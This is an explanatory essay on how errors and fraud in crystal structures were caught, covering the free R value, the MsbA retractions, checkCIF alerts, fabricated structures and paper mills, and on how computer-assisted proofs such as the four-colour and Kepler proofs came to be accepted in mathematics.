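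Some of the resulting models were completely wrong, especially in the second half of the 1980s, and several appeared in prestigious journals. In 1988 a Los Angeles group published a structure of RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide, in which the chain of the smaller subunit ran essentially backwards through a poor map. A group in Uppsala built it correctly. In the first model of photoactive yellow protein, atoms were typically 15 Å from their positions in the corrected model, about ten times the length of a chemical bond. Another model, of the enzyme D-alanyl-D-alanine peptidase, included most of the regular stretches but connected them in the wrong order. Its builders had to guess the amino acid sequence from the map because nobody had yet determined it.

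Brändén and Jones warned in *Between objectivity and subjectivity* (1990) that protein structures could contain errors that are difficult to identify, and held crystallographers responsible for keeping wrong structures out of the literature. At the time, people generally took an R value below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially correct. Kleywegt thinks this was probably true at high resolution.

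To test the rule, Alwyn Jones and colleagues (1991) and then Kleywegt and Jones (1995) built wrong models on purpose. In the 1995 test, they took real X-ray data, traced the protein backwards through the map and refined the result with standard methods. The R value was low, and the bond lengths looked good because the refinement program had held them near their ideal values.

### The free R value

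Axel Brünger's *Free R value* (1992) took its remedy from cross-validation, already a standard way to test models in statistics. Before refinement starts, the crystallographer sets aside a random 5% to 10% of the beams, which the program never uses to adjust the model. At the end, the crystallographer applies the usual formula to the reserved beams alone to get the free R value.

In the example above, suppose a fourth beam had been set aside. If its measured height is 50 and the model predicts 75, the free R value is 25/50, or 0.50, while the ordinary R value is 0.03. The model fits the beams the program used much better than the one set aside.

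The method suits crystallography because every atom contributes to every beam. A real improvement anywhere in the model should therefore improve the fit to the reserved beams too, while an adjustment that only fits noise should not. For the same reason, one reserved set is enough. Laskowski contrasts this with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), another way to find protein structures, in which each measurement used for this test describes only part of the molecule. NMR researchers therefore have to repeat the whole calculation with different reserved sets.

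In 1997 Brünger suggested treating any model with a free R value above 0.40 with caution. Random structures can have free R values as low as 0.40, so a model above that threshold may predict new data hardly better than chance. In November 2001 about 20 structures in the Protein Data Bank exceeded it, mostly at resolutions of 3 to 4 Å. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a model below it can still be wrong. Crystallographers therefore also look at the gap between R and free R, which should be small. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*, which describes the refinement software Phenix, treats a free R value that rises while R falls as a reason to rethink the refinement.

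The test works only if nothing about the reserved beams has reached the model, and there are several ways it can:

- **Earlier refinement.** If a crystallographer refines against all the data and only then reserves some, the model has already adapted to the reserved beams. *PDB_REDO*, a project that refines published structures again, distrusts a free R value that is lower than the ordinary one or much closer to it than expected.
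- **Repeated copies.** Some crystals contain several copies of the same protein in one unit, so different beams carry related information. A randomly chosen reserved beam may then closely resemble one that the program used.
- **Repeated choices.** As in any cross-validation, the reserved beams lose their value if the crystallographer uses them to choose between models.

### The swapped sign

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published the first structure of MsbA. This bacterial protein is an ABC transporter, one of a family of cell-membrane pumps that help bacteria and cancer cells resist drugs. By the end of 2005 the group had published four more papers on MsbA and another pump, EmrE. All five papers were wrong, and the group retracted them after discovering that its own data-conversion program had reversed a sign.

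The sign belonged to a small difference that crystallographers use to find phases. Each beam (h, k, l) has an opposite beam (−h, −k, −l), and the two normally have the same strength. Heavy atoms soaked into the crystal make them slightly unequal. If the wave heights are 103 and 100, the difference is +3. Chang's program exchanged the two values, so +3 became −3.

The error then passed through the calculation as follows:

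1. Software finds the heavy atoms from the sizes of the differences. Two arrangements always fit equally well, and each is the mirror image of the other.
2. The crystallographer uses both to calculate maps of the protein. Normally the correct arrangement gives a readable map and its mirror image gives nonsense.
3. With the sign reversed, the mirror-image arrangement gives the readable map, and this map shows a mirror image of the protein.

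Proteins differ from their mirror images. For example, their helices twist to the right, but in the reversed map they twisted to the left. The group fitted right-handed helices into the map without noticing the reversal. The density also broke off in the loops between helices, and the group joined some of the helices in the wrong order.

Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reproduced the mistake by reversing the sign in data from two other proteins and running standard software. With detailed data (1.8 Å), a score that crystallographers use to judge phases was 73.5% for the correct data and 73.6% for the reversed data. With poorer data (3.8 Å), the scores were 64.8% and 64.3%. The software could not detect the reversal because its statistics depend on the sizes of the differences, which had not changed.

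Someone looking at a good enough map could have detected the error. Jeffrey could still see which way the helices twisted at 3.8 Å, but it was very difficult at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA structure. Poor resolution therefore explains the error in the first paper better than in the later ones, since three of the five structures had resolutions of 3.7 or 3.8 Å. Jeffrey thinks the group relied on the earlier structure when interpreting its later maps. The five papers therefore supported one another much less than five independent determinations would have.

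### Why the fit looked acceptable

The free R value was a warning sign at first. With one copy of the model, the 2001 structure had a free R value of 45%, well above Brünger's threshold. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and switched to a method that describes the protein with 16 overlapping copies, each of which can take a slightly different position. This lowered the free R value to 38%.

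Sixteen copies have 16 times as many parameters as one, and measurements were already scarce at 4.5 Å. But extra parameters alone should not improve the fit to reserved beams. Jeffrey's explanation is that letting the atoms' positions vary did describe the data better. The right-handed helices were in roughly the correct places, so spreading them out probably made them match the blurred density in the map better, even though the path of the chain was wrong.

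Choosing the reserved beams at random also helped hide the error. The repeating unit of this crystal held eight copies of the protein, so the reserved beams were related to the ones used in refinement. Jeffrey recommends reserving beams in narrow bands of resolution to reduce this problem, but says the size of the problem is hard to measure. Chang's laboratory also left out weak beams in at least three of the later structures. When it refined the corrected MsbA structures both ways, leaving out the weak beams lowered the R values by up to four percentage points.

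The table shows Jeffrey's comparison of the published wrong models with the corrected ones. All the wrong models except the one in the first row used several copies.

| Structure | Wrong model, R / free R | Corrected model, R / free R |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli*, one copy | 38% / 45% | 28% / 31% |
| MsbA from *E. coli*, 16 copies | 27% / 38% | 28% / 31% |
| MsbA from *Salmonella* | 28% / 33% | 34% / 36% |
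| EmrE with a bound molecule | 28% / 35% | 33% / 36% |
| EmrE alone | 32% / 35% | 34% / 36% |

In the last three rows the wrong model has the better free R value. The comparison slightly favors the wrong models, because the corrected models' figures include the weak beams. But leaving those beams out of the *Salmonella* refinement lowers the corrected free R value only to 35%, still above the wrong model's 33%. Other structures at resolutions of 4.0 to 4.5 Å had free R values averaging 33% and ranging from 22% to 45%, so a referee would not have found 38% unusual, let alone 33%.

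Jeffrey, an outsider working from published statistics, infers that getting the free R value into a "publishable range" seems to have mattered more than checking how well the model fitted the map. Chang told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, a news report, that the error was in about ten lines of code and that "I didn't question it then". Other laboratories could not easily have questioned the code either, because its source was unavailable. Jeffrey recommends using widely shared, well-tested programs.

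### How another structure exposed it

In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published a more detailed structure of a related bacterial transporter, and it did not match Chang's. Chang's group then traced the disagreement to its program and retracted the papers, which other researchers had by then cited 729 times.

Some biochemists had doubted the structures from the start. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London, who studied these transporters, said his group knew the first structure was wrong but could not prove why. Experiments on related proteins suggested a different arrangement.

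Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, reports that several scientists could not publish results because the results seemed to contradict the structures, and that at least one lost a grant application for the same reason. These results were the best independent check anyone had, but reviewers took the conflict to mean that the experiments were wrong. Petsko blames how persuasive the pictures were and the pressure to publish first, and credits Locher for finishing a structure that another group had apparently already solved.

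Petsko also argues that the only reliable test of a protein structure is whether it makes sense given what is already known about the molecule. This test would have caught the MsbA error, but it would also count against a correct structure that overturned a mistaken belief. *Types of errors* notes that a model should explain earlier observations but sometimes disproves them. When a structure conflicts with biochemical results, there is good reason to look for errors in both.

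### Weak and strong checks

Kleywegt and Jones had already explained why some checks fail. They called a check weak if it compares a model with information used to build it, and strong if it uses other information. A weak check mainly shows whether the refinement program worked. The ordinary R value is weak because the program adjusted the model to fit the same beams that R is calculated from, and good bond lengths are weak evidence because the program imposed them. A bad result on a weak check is still worth investigating.

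The free R value is a strong check if the reserved beams were not used in the fitting. Another is the Ramachandran plot, which shows the two angles at which the chain turns at each amino acid. Most combinations of angles would make atoms collide, so nearly all the points in a correct model fall in a few small regions. Biological experiments are also strong checks if the builders did not rely on them.

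In 1990 the Uppsala group defended its RuBisCO model with this kind of evidence, none of which depended on refinement. In its model, the heavy atoms sat next to amino acids likely to bind them, and the subunit had a core of water-repelling amino acids, as proteins generally do. The amino acids that stay the same across species lay where the subunits touch. A stretch missing from the bacterial version of the protein fell in a loop, where the chain can lose a piece without disturbing the rest.

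Later programs automated some of this reasoning. In *Examples*, Dym, Eisenberg and Yeates (2006) ran several of them on the wrong RuBisCO model, which Eisenberg had co-authored. ERRAT placed about 40% of the wrong model's amino acids in suspect regions, compared with 2% of the final model's. VERIFY3D, which scores how well each amino acid suits its surroundings, gave the wrong model 15 and the final model 55. A correct structure of that length should score about 58.

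The strength of a check depends on how the model was built. Jeffrey compared one part of MsbA with a related protein of known structure. In the *Salmonella* case, the wrong model matched the relative slightly better than the correct one did, and over more atoms. Jeffrey suggests this happened because the builders already knew the two proteins were related. If they used the relative as a guide, the match is not evidence that their model was correct.

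A strong check can also become weak when people optimize for it. Richardson, Williams and colleagues make software that reports clashes, which are atoms placed too close together. In *Model validation* (2018), they encourage crystallographers to fix clashes throughout model building. The average number of clashes in newly deposited structures of middling resolution has fallen from 11 to 4 per 1,000 atoms since 2002, which probably reflects better models. But a low clash score is less independent evidence when the builder worked to reduce it. They warn against nudging atoms just past the program's limit, and recommend using as many measures as feasible because someone can improve any one of them at the expense of the others.

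### Making the measurements public

Other crystallographers could do few of these checks on the Chang structures. For the first structure, Chang's group had deposited only one atom per amino acid, so nobody could plot its chain angles or look for clashes. The group had deposited the X-ray measurements for only one of the five structures. Many journals had rules about depositing data but did not enforce them.

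On February 1, 2008, the organizations that run the Protein Data Bank began requiring researchers to deposit their X-ray measurements. Anyone can now recalculate a map and see whether the model fits it, or refine the structure again with different methods. Public measurements also improved the checks. Richardson and colleagues used the measurements to filter out poorly supported side groups, which gave them a cleaner standard for judging new ones.

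Having the measurements does not expose every error. If a laboratory deposits data that a faulty program has already processed, another laboratory that uses the data will start with the same error. It could still notice that the model fits the map badly, as it would have with MsbA, but it might need the raw images and the code to find the cause.

The data bank also asked a group of specialists to update its checks. In *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank*, Read, Adams and colleagues (2011) recommended showing how each structure ranks against the whole archive and against others of similar resolution. They also wanted journal editors and referees to receive a short report before publication, when a structure is usually not yet public. They wrote that their checks would have flagged the well-known wrong structures, though checks are easier to choose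 when the errors are already known.

These reports were only advisory, because in 2009 the data bank still had no way to reject even a highly suspicious model. Chang's corrected structures of MsbA and EmrE, published in late 2007, were deposited with only one atom per amino acid, like the first wrong structure.

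## What checks did crystallography add when non-specialists could solve structures?

By the time the Protein Data Bank updated its checks, some journals had been testing small-molecule structures automatically for over ten years. They started because there were too many for experts to read. In the late 1960s, a routine structure took a well-equipped laboratory several months. Forty years later, a chemist could measure a crystal, solve and refine the structure, and submit a report within a day. Spek (2009), in *Structure validation in chemical crystallography*, puts the number of published small-molecule structures at about 1,000 in 1967 and over 35,000 in 2007, doubling roughly every eight years.

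Most of these structures came from chemists who wanted to confirm that they had made the intended compound, as major chemistry journals generally required. Many had little training in crystallography and relied on automatic software. Experienced referees had also become much scarcer. Spek gives no count of them, but he describes how easily a paper could avoid them because chemistry journals had moved crystallographic details into footnotes and supplementary files. A structure could therefore appear in print before any crystallographer had looked at it.

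In one such mistake, a crystal structure of a natural product with anticancer activity showed an oxygen atom where there was really a nitrogen with a hydrogen attached. Raymond and Girolami (2023) write in *Pathological crystal structures* that this error, along with others in the compound's NMR data, led several research groups to spend years trying to make the wrong compound.

Individual crystallographers had been catching errors after publication. In 1979 Richard Marsh and Verner Schomaker published a list of structures with the wrong symmetry, and Marsh kept adding to it for years. Crystallographers who appeared on a list had been "Marshed", according to *Mythical compounds* (Fanwick, 2023). Marsh sometimes had to retype a paper's measurements from printed tables before he could test them.

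### A file that programs could read

In 1991 Syd Hall, Frank Allen and David Brown published the Crystallographic Information File (CIF), a plain text format in which a standard name labels each value, such as the length of one edge of the unit cell. The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) came to regard the precise definition of each name as the format's most important feature. If every laboratory means the same thing by a name, a program that wasn't used in the original work can check the reported value by recalculating it.

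Hall was also an editor of *Acta Crystallographica Section C*, an IUCr journal, and persuaded George Sheldrick to make the next version of SHELX, SHELXL-93, write its results as a CIF. SHELXL-93 was soon in wide use, and the journal adopted the format for submissions in 1994. Authors disliked it at first, but they used it because they wanted to publish and their refinement program already produced most of the file.

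Automatic testing began in 1997 with a program called checkCIF. It looked for missing information and for values outside the normal range. Hall then invited Anton Spek of Utrecht University to add tests from PLATON, his own program, which uses the atomic positions to do fresh calculations. There were about 400 tests by 2009. A submission now goes through these steps:

1. The author's refinement program writes the CIF, and the author uploads it to the IUCr's website or runs PLATON in the laboratory.
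2. The software checks that the file is complete, recalculates what it can, and compares the structure with what is normal for similar ones.
3. It lists possible problems as alerts, graded by severity.
4. The author corrects each serious problem or explains in a reply form why the result is right.
5. Referees and an editor read the structure, the alerts and the replies, and decide.

The table's examples of each grade come from Linden (2013), *Validating a small-unit-cell structure; understanding checkCIF reports*, a set of slides by a *Section C* editor.

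| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious | The file gives a distance as 1.9 Å, but the atomic positions put it at 5.8 Å |
| B | Significant | The crystal contains an unexplained empty space |
| C | Outside the normal range | Two atoms are unusually close together |
| G | General point to check | The formula has 54 hydrogen atoms and the model has 41 |

An alert can also point to a real and interesting feature, so the software does not accept or reject structures. Spek would have liked a tool that reliably sorted structures into good, adequate, poor and wrong, but thought checkCIF was far from that. Many of its thresholds came from experience and tradition. Stricter ones would have caught more errors but produced more false alarms.

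### Missed symmetry

Every crystal has one of 230 possible patterns of symmetry, called space groups, and crystallographers often assign a crystal one with too little symmetry. Some of these mistakes hardly matter, but missing a center of symmetry, which gives every atom at (x, y, z) an identical partner at (−x, −y, −z), can badly distort a structure.

If the crystallographer misses the center of symmetry, the refinement program treats the two atoms in each symmetric pair as independent and has about twice as many numbers to adjust. The data can barely determine the extra ones. Suppose one pair contributes 50 to a beam whose wave has a height of 100. Moving the two atoms a sixtieth of a wavelength in opposite directions, which keeps the symmetry, can change the height by about 5%. Moving both that far in the same direction changes it by only about 0.1%. Small measurement errors can therefore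 shift the atoms a long way, much as they can shift the point where two nearly parallel lines cross.

This happened to a compound of the metal praseodymium in 2000. The paper discussed unusual differences between bond lengths in detail, but they came entirely from the faulty refinement. A reader suggested adding the center of symmetry, and the structure then looked normal. Spek later ran checkCIF on the original file, and it flagged the space group and many other problems.

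PLATON finds such cases by testing whether some symmetry operation would carry nearly every atom onto another atom, within a tolerance. Because of that tolerance, it also flags structures that are only almost symmetric. In one compound from 2008, the extra symmetry would have required two angles of the unit cell to be exactly 90°, but both were off by 0.3°, so leaving it out was correct.

### Missing hydrogens and wrong elements

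Hydrogen has only one electron and scatters X-rays weakly, so crystallographers can easily overlook it. In 2002 a paper reported a stable form of an ion that chemists expected to be very unstable, with a flat ring of five carbon atoms. Two of the groups attached to the ring stuck out of its plane, which the paper attributed to the way the ions packed together in the crystal. Other chemists soon showed that the ring had two more hydrogen atoms than reported, so the ion was a less interesting one. They could confirm this easily because the X-ray measurements were available, and a map of the electron density that the model left unexplained showed both atoms.

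Raymond and Girolami also give a rough rule that crystallographers cannot easily tell two elements apart by X-ray scattering if their atomic numbers differ by less than 10%, as those of gold (79) and tungsten (74) do. Chemists retracted several reports of unusual compounds of gold, palladium or platinum, including one in *Science*, because the metal was tungsten.

The most useful automatic test for mislabeled atoms came from a 1976 paper by F. L. Hirshfeld that was not about validation. Two atoms joined by a stiff bond vibrate together along it, so the model should show them equally spread out in that direction. If the crystallographer has labeled an oxygen atom, with eight electrons, as nitrogen, with seven, the program can make up for the missing electron by making the atom more compact, so its spread no longer matches its neighbor's.

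Linden describes an error in the other direction, in which a compound was reported as a "rarely seen" chemical form containing an oxygen atom. The Hirshfeld test showed a mismatch of almost 12 times the standard uncertainty (the estimated measurement error). Replacing the oxygen with nitrogen in the model removed the alert and lowered the R value from 0.059 to 0.046.

But people can ignore a correct alert. In 2007 *Section C* published the structure of a "novel heterocyclic compound" made from sodium carbonate and ammonia, reportedly with a frame of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms. A reader who was also one of the journal's editors noticed that it looked like borax, a common mineral. The atoms reported as carbon were boron and those reported as nitrogen were oxygen, and the Hirshfeld test had raised alerts about them. None of the ingredients contained boron, and Raymond and Girolami suggest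 that the boron came from the glass of the reaction vessel.

They accept that identifying the wrong atoms was an honest mistake. But the paper also reported a chemical analysis whose percentages of carbon and nitrogen matched the wrong formula perfectly. They conclude that somebody made up the analysis, because the crystals contained neither element. A real measurement would have exposed the error at once.

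### Did anyone read the alerts?

Spek ran the tests on 35,760 structures that the Cambridge Structural Database had added in 2006 and early 2007. The software indicated a different space group for 384 of them, or about 1%. Some of these must have been false alarms, but many were probably real, since Spek found that chemistry journals were still publishing structures that had been assigned too little symmetry.

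In three of the IUCr's own journals, by contrast, the checks had "essentially eliminated" such long-standing errors, according to Spek. He helped build the system he was assessing, but all the journals he compared had access to the same free software. The IUCr required the report and had editors who understood it. Most major chemistry journals also asked for validation, but often published structures that no expert had inspected. Spek often heard the excuse that crystallographic details delayed "the publication of important chemistry".

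Alerts also changed how people behaved. Linden describes an author who had left out a hydrogen atom and insisted the structure was fine because the software had raised no serious alert, only a G-level one. The IUCr warns that referees may relax when they see no A-level alerts, and that authors may adjust their results to avoid them. Spek (2020) warns in *checkCIF validation ALERTS* that people often get a low R value by discarding, without justification, measurements that fit badly. Discarding them can also disable other tests that depend on those measurements, such as the one for twinning.

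### Checking the measurements

A twinned crystal consists of two or more crystals that have grown together in different orientations, so some of their beams overlap. Suppose 45% of the crystal has a second orientation, and two overlapping beams would have strengths of 100 and 500 on their own. The detector records 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 500 = 280, while a model that ignores twinning predicts 100. PLATON takes the 50 beams that most exceed their predicted strength and looks for a rotation that would place a strong beam on top of each one. If the same rotation works for many of them, the crystal is probably twinned. In a cobalt compound with a 45% twin, allowing for the twinning should lower the R value by 0.10.

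Nobody can run this test without the measured strength of each beam. In 2009 journals outside the IUCr did not require authors to deposit these measurements, and the Cambridge database did not store them. The IUCr's journals required them, so their software could recalculate the R value instead of accepting the author's figure. In one of Linden's examples the author reported 0.033 and the recalculation gave 0.144, because the measurement file came from a refinement that had left out a water molecule. The same comparison can reveal hand edits made to the atoms after the refinement.

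### Faked structures in the IUCr's own journal

The archived measurements also revealed a fraud that the IUCr's editors had thought almost inconceivable. Spek was testing the checking programs on files from back issues of *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, which published short structure reports. Some old papers had odd distances between metal atoms and their neighbors and produced Hirshfeld alerts that he could not explain. He then found that authors had swapped the metals and reported more than one structure from the same set of measurements.

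The authors took real data for a compound whose structure was already known. They replaced the metal in the model, for example copper with zinc, nickel or iron, and reported the result as a new compound. In other versions they changed lighter atoms, such as by replacing an OH group with fluorine. To avoid detection, they changed the unit cell dimensions by up to 4% and deleted the data for some of the diffracted beams. They reported 18 supposedly original structures from one data set.

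In 2010 the journal announced that two groups at one Chinese university had falsified at least 70 structures, most published in 2007. The authors admitted the falsification and agreed to the retractions. *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* (Helliwell and Massera, 2022) dates the fabricated papers in the journal to roughly 2004 to 2011, so the first announcement did not cover them all.

The fakes had passed the journal's checks because most of each structure was genuine. Copper and zinc have atomic numbers of 29 and 30, so swapping one for the other raised the R value only slightly. Tests on a single file compare the model with its own data, and those data were real. To prove the fraud, the investigators had to compare files from different papers. Using a program by Toine Schreurs of Utrecht University, they found that supposedly different compounds had identical measurements apart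 from the deletions.

Editors had already rejected many other suspicious submissions, but had attributed each one to incompetence or an honest mistake. Some of the published fakes were also chemically impossible, and a chemist reading them carefully could have objected without special software.

### A paper mill

In April 2022, David Bimler, who investigates scientific misconduct under the name Smut Clyde, posted a study of about 800 papers that seemed to come from one paper mill, a business that writes papers and sells authorship. Chemistry World reported that he linked them by their recycled images, peculiar phrases, odd methods sections and irrelevant references. The listed authors were doctors at Chinese hospitals, where promotion could depend on publishing. Under a 2020 policy in Beijing, for example, a deputy chief physician needed two first-author papers and a chief physician needed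 three.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which runs the Cambridge Structural Database, linked 992 of its structures to these papers. Bimler had said that the papers were fabricated but had not claimed that the crystal data were, so CCDC had to look for evidence in each case, as it explains in its *November 2023 Update on Our Ongoing Investigations in to Structures* (2023). In 36 cases it found almost the same measurements in another entry with a different chemical formula. Structures were especially hard to assess when authors had not supplied the measurements.

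By December 2025, more than three and a half years after Bimler's study, CCDC (2025) had retracted 686 of the 992 structures, or 69%. It had cleared another 39 after a review with the publishers. The other 267 remain in the database because the journals have not retracted those papers and CCDC aims to record everything published, but CCDC has removed their three-dimensional coordinates. It has also removed the chemical diagrams for a small number that it has its own doubts about.

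Removing the coordinates keeps these structures out of the database's libraries of typical bond lengths and angles, where fabricated entries could make later fabrications look more normal.

Not all of the 686 are proven fakes, because CCDC retracts a structure whenever a journal retracts the paper, even if the reason has nothing to do with the crystal data. The database also depends largely on the journals, some of which have little interest in retracting anything. *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) reports that Gregory Ferrence, a chemist at Illinois State University, at first objected that CCDC was only flagging suspect structures, but later accepted that its job is to archive what journals publish.

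### Could a careful fake get through?

CCDC now compares each new structure with every structure already in its database, which should catch anyone who copies old data and makes only crude changes. It hired a data integrity specialist in 2018 and keeps some of its methods secret. The Crystallography Open Database, a separate archive, had caught 159 frauds by 2023.

Experts disagree about how many fakes might remain undetected. Ferrence thinks it is very difficult to produce a fake that no other scientist could spot. François-Xavier Coudert, a computational chemist, thinks the checks caught people who faked structures "not very cleverly" and would probably miss a careful, physically realistic fake. Sylvain Bernès, a crystallographer, told Chemistry World that software that can also invent the measurements is readily available, and that checking a structure takes longer than faking one. The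 known cases can't settle this, because they include only the fakes that somebody caught. Coudert still doubts that the databases contain thousands more, because a convincing fake takes skill.

Honest errors can pass the same tests. Schlesinger, Fitterer and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous structure determination from powder data*, studied an orange pigment that formed only a fine powder. A powder gives much less information than a single crystal because its diffracted beams overlap, and this one produced only a few sharp peaks. They fitted about 21 million random structures to the pattern and found four models that fit well. The molecules were packed differently in each, yet all four were chemically sensible and raised few alerts in checkCIF. Any of them could have been published, although at least two were completely wrong. To choose between the models, they had to use other evidence,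 including the compound's color, NMR measurements and calculations of each arrangement's energy.

At first, authors deposited only the atomic positions. Later they added the final list of beam strengths. SHELXL now stores the individual measurements, before it averages equivalent beams, along with the refinement instructions. Another crystallographer can use these to rerun the refinement or try a different space group. SHELXL also adds checksums, numbers that no longer match if someone edits the data afterward.

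The original detector images would allow a still deeper check, because someone could recalculate the beam strengths from them. Helliwell and Massera find that small-molecule crystallographers have been less interested in archiving these images than protein crystallographers have. Small-molecule crystallographers have also never adopted the free R value, probably because they usually have plenty of measurements for each number they adjust.

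### The checks in 2026

Spek (2026) writes in *On the SHELX, PLATON and IUCr/checkCIF crystal structure validation platform* that the IUCr's *Acta Crystallographica* journals and other major journals now require the beam strengths to be deposited. If the file of beam strengths is missing, PLATON can usually recreate it by running SHELXL on the data stored in the CIF. This works less well for structures refined with other programs, which may require the original software. Spek also writes that checkCIF still only partly validates structures from powders and some other less common types. In 2023 the IUCr's chief executive complained that some journals were still publishing structures without the beam strengths, so the rules may not be followed everywhere.

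The databases have added their own searches. Vitaliy Kurlin of the University of Liverpool found that 8,343 structures in the Cambridge database, or 0.62%, were nearly identical to another entry. CCDC staff replied in February 2026 that most were probably legitimate, because researchers often measure the same compound again or refine old data with better methods. But Kurlin had also found five pairs with identical atomic positions for different compounds. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues report in *Duplicate Dilemma* that CCDC and the journals investigated, and that three structures were corrected or retracted. CCDC now runs its own integrity checks before each release of the database.

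The remaining errors are probably more common among the top candidates in a computer search than in these databases as a whole. Chemists screen thousands of metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules, for uses such as storing gas. A model with missing atoms can appear to have properties that no real material has, which could put it near the top of the ranking. Chung and Lah (2026), in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, write that recent studies have found structural errors in more than half of the top-performing candidates.

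## When does a computation count as a mathematical proof?

A crystallographer can publish a structure with a few minor alerts, because a structure is an estimate and readers expect small errors. A proof can't contain even one wrong step, so a calculation that is almost certainly right to eleven digits doesn't prove anything by itself. Computers have nevertheless helped prove theorems since the 1970s, and in 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics. One of those proofs is so long that nobody has read it. Mathematicians accept it because of standards that developed over fifty years of argument about earlier computer proofs.

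### Calculating with guaranteed bounds

Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number instead of one rounded value. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On a machine with three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and 2/7 becomes 0.285 to 0.286. Their sum must lie between 0.618 and 0.620, which proves that it is less than 0.621.

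Intervals can also be used to prove statements about infinitely many numbers. Suppose we want to show that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.3 when x is between 0 and 1. If we treat the whole range as one interval, x and 1 − x can each be as large as 1, so the upper bound for the product is 1, which is too large to prove the claim. If we cut the range into ten equal pieces, the bounds are smaller. Between 0.4 and 0.5, x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x is at most 0.6, so the product is at most 0.3. The piece from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the same bound, and the other eight give smaller ones. The pieces cover every x, so the proof is complete. A hundred pieces would give a bound of 0.255, closer to the true maximum of 0.25. The bound is never below the true maximum, so intervals that are too wide can fail to prove a true statement but can't prove a false one.

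In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz simulated three short equations and got a path that looped around two centers without ever repeating. Mathematicians call this shape the Lorenz attractor. The simulation could not prove that it exists. Nearby paths separate so fast that a tiny rounding error soon puts the computed path somewhere else entirely, and the pattern might have come from the arithmetic. In the late 1990s Warwick Tucker, a doctoral student at Uppsala, proved that the attractor is real:

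1. He chose a flat slice that the paths keep crossing and covered part of it with small rectangles.
2. A program followed each rectangle forward with interval arithmetic until it returned to the slice, splitting it whenever it grew too large.
3. The program checked that every piece landed back inside the covered area, so a path that starts there can never escape.
4. It also checked that the flow stretches every piece in one direction, which forces nearby paths apart.

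Tucker only needed to show that all the paths came back to the right area, so he didn't need to know any single path accurately. Paths that pass close to one particular point slow almost to a stop, and no program could follow them all for long enough, so he used separate estimates for that region.

The proof is valid only if the program is correct. In 2018 Fabian Immler published a version in which he also verified the code using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

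### The four-color theorem

Mathematicians began arguing about computer proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colors are enough for any flat map on which neighboring countries must differ. If some maps needed five colors, at least one of them would have the fewest countries. That map couldn't contain a country with only three neighbors, because we could merge that country with a neighbor, color the smaller map with four colors, then restore the country and give it a color its neighbors don't use.

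An arrangement of countries is called reducible if the smallest map that needs five colors can't contain it. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 reducible arrangements, later cut to 1,482, and showed that every map must contain at least one of them, so no map needs five colors.

To prove the four color theorem, Appel and Haken showed by hand, in hundreds of pages of diagrams, that every map must contain at least one of a set of arrangements of regions. A computer took over a thousand hours to show that the arrangements were reducible, meaning that none of them could appear in a smallest map needing five colors. Referees could read the diagrams, but they could only check the computer's work by comparing it with the output of a separate program.

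The serious error in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was in the half that relied on diagrams. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, reported that he had checked about 40% of that half and found the mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the original proof, soon gave up and wrote their own, which used 633 arrangements. By 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had checked a version of that proof with a proof assistant.

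### Two objections from 1979

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and be convinced. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's calculations, so he argued that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem was relying on a kind of experiment, in which a machine had run a program and printed a result. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof.

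Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof, so a computer only gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations had always depended on trusting whoever did them. The human computers' duplicate sums and check columns support this point, as does the mistake that Schmidt found. But Tymoczko had identified a practical difference. A reader who doubts a written proof can look for the bad step, while a reader who doubted Appel and Haken's calculations had to write a program to check them.

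The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to the idea of formally proving that software is correct. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, lecture on it, simplify it and use it, which tends to expose mistakes. A formal proof about a program, they said, would be thousands of lines long and so dull that nobody would read it, and this process could never start. Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop programs and proofs together, called their article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

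Proof assistants provided a better answer. Nobody has to read the formal proof if many people have examined the program that checks it. This addresses whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't replace the lectures and simplifications, which also taught people why it is true.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, proved that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Johannes Kepler had proposed this in 1611. The proof came with about three gigabytes of programs and data. Much of the computing was done to prove inequalities with interval arithmetic, by cutting ranges into pieces as in the example above, but with several variables at once.

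The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to review Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years, their chairman reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

Hales had already started Flyspeck, a project to produce a proof that machines could check completely. It took eleven years, ending in August 2014, and the paper describing it has 22 authors. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. During the project, Hales published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal. Flyspeck showed that a proof assistant could fully check a proof that twelve experts could not, but few mathematicians would spend eleven years verifying a theorem they already believed.

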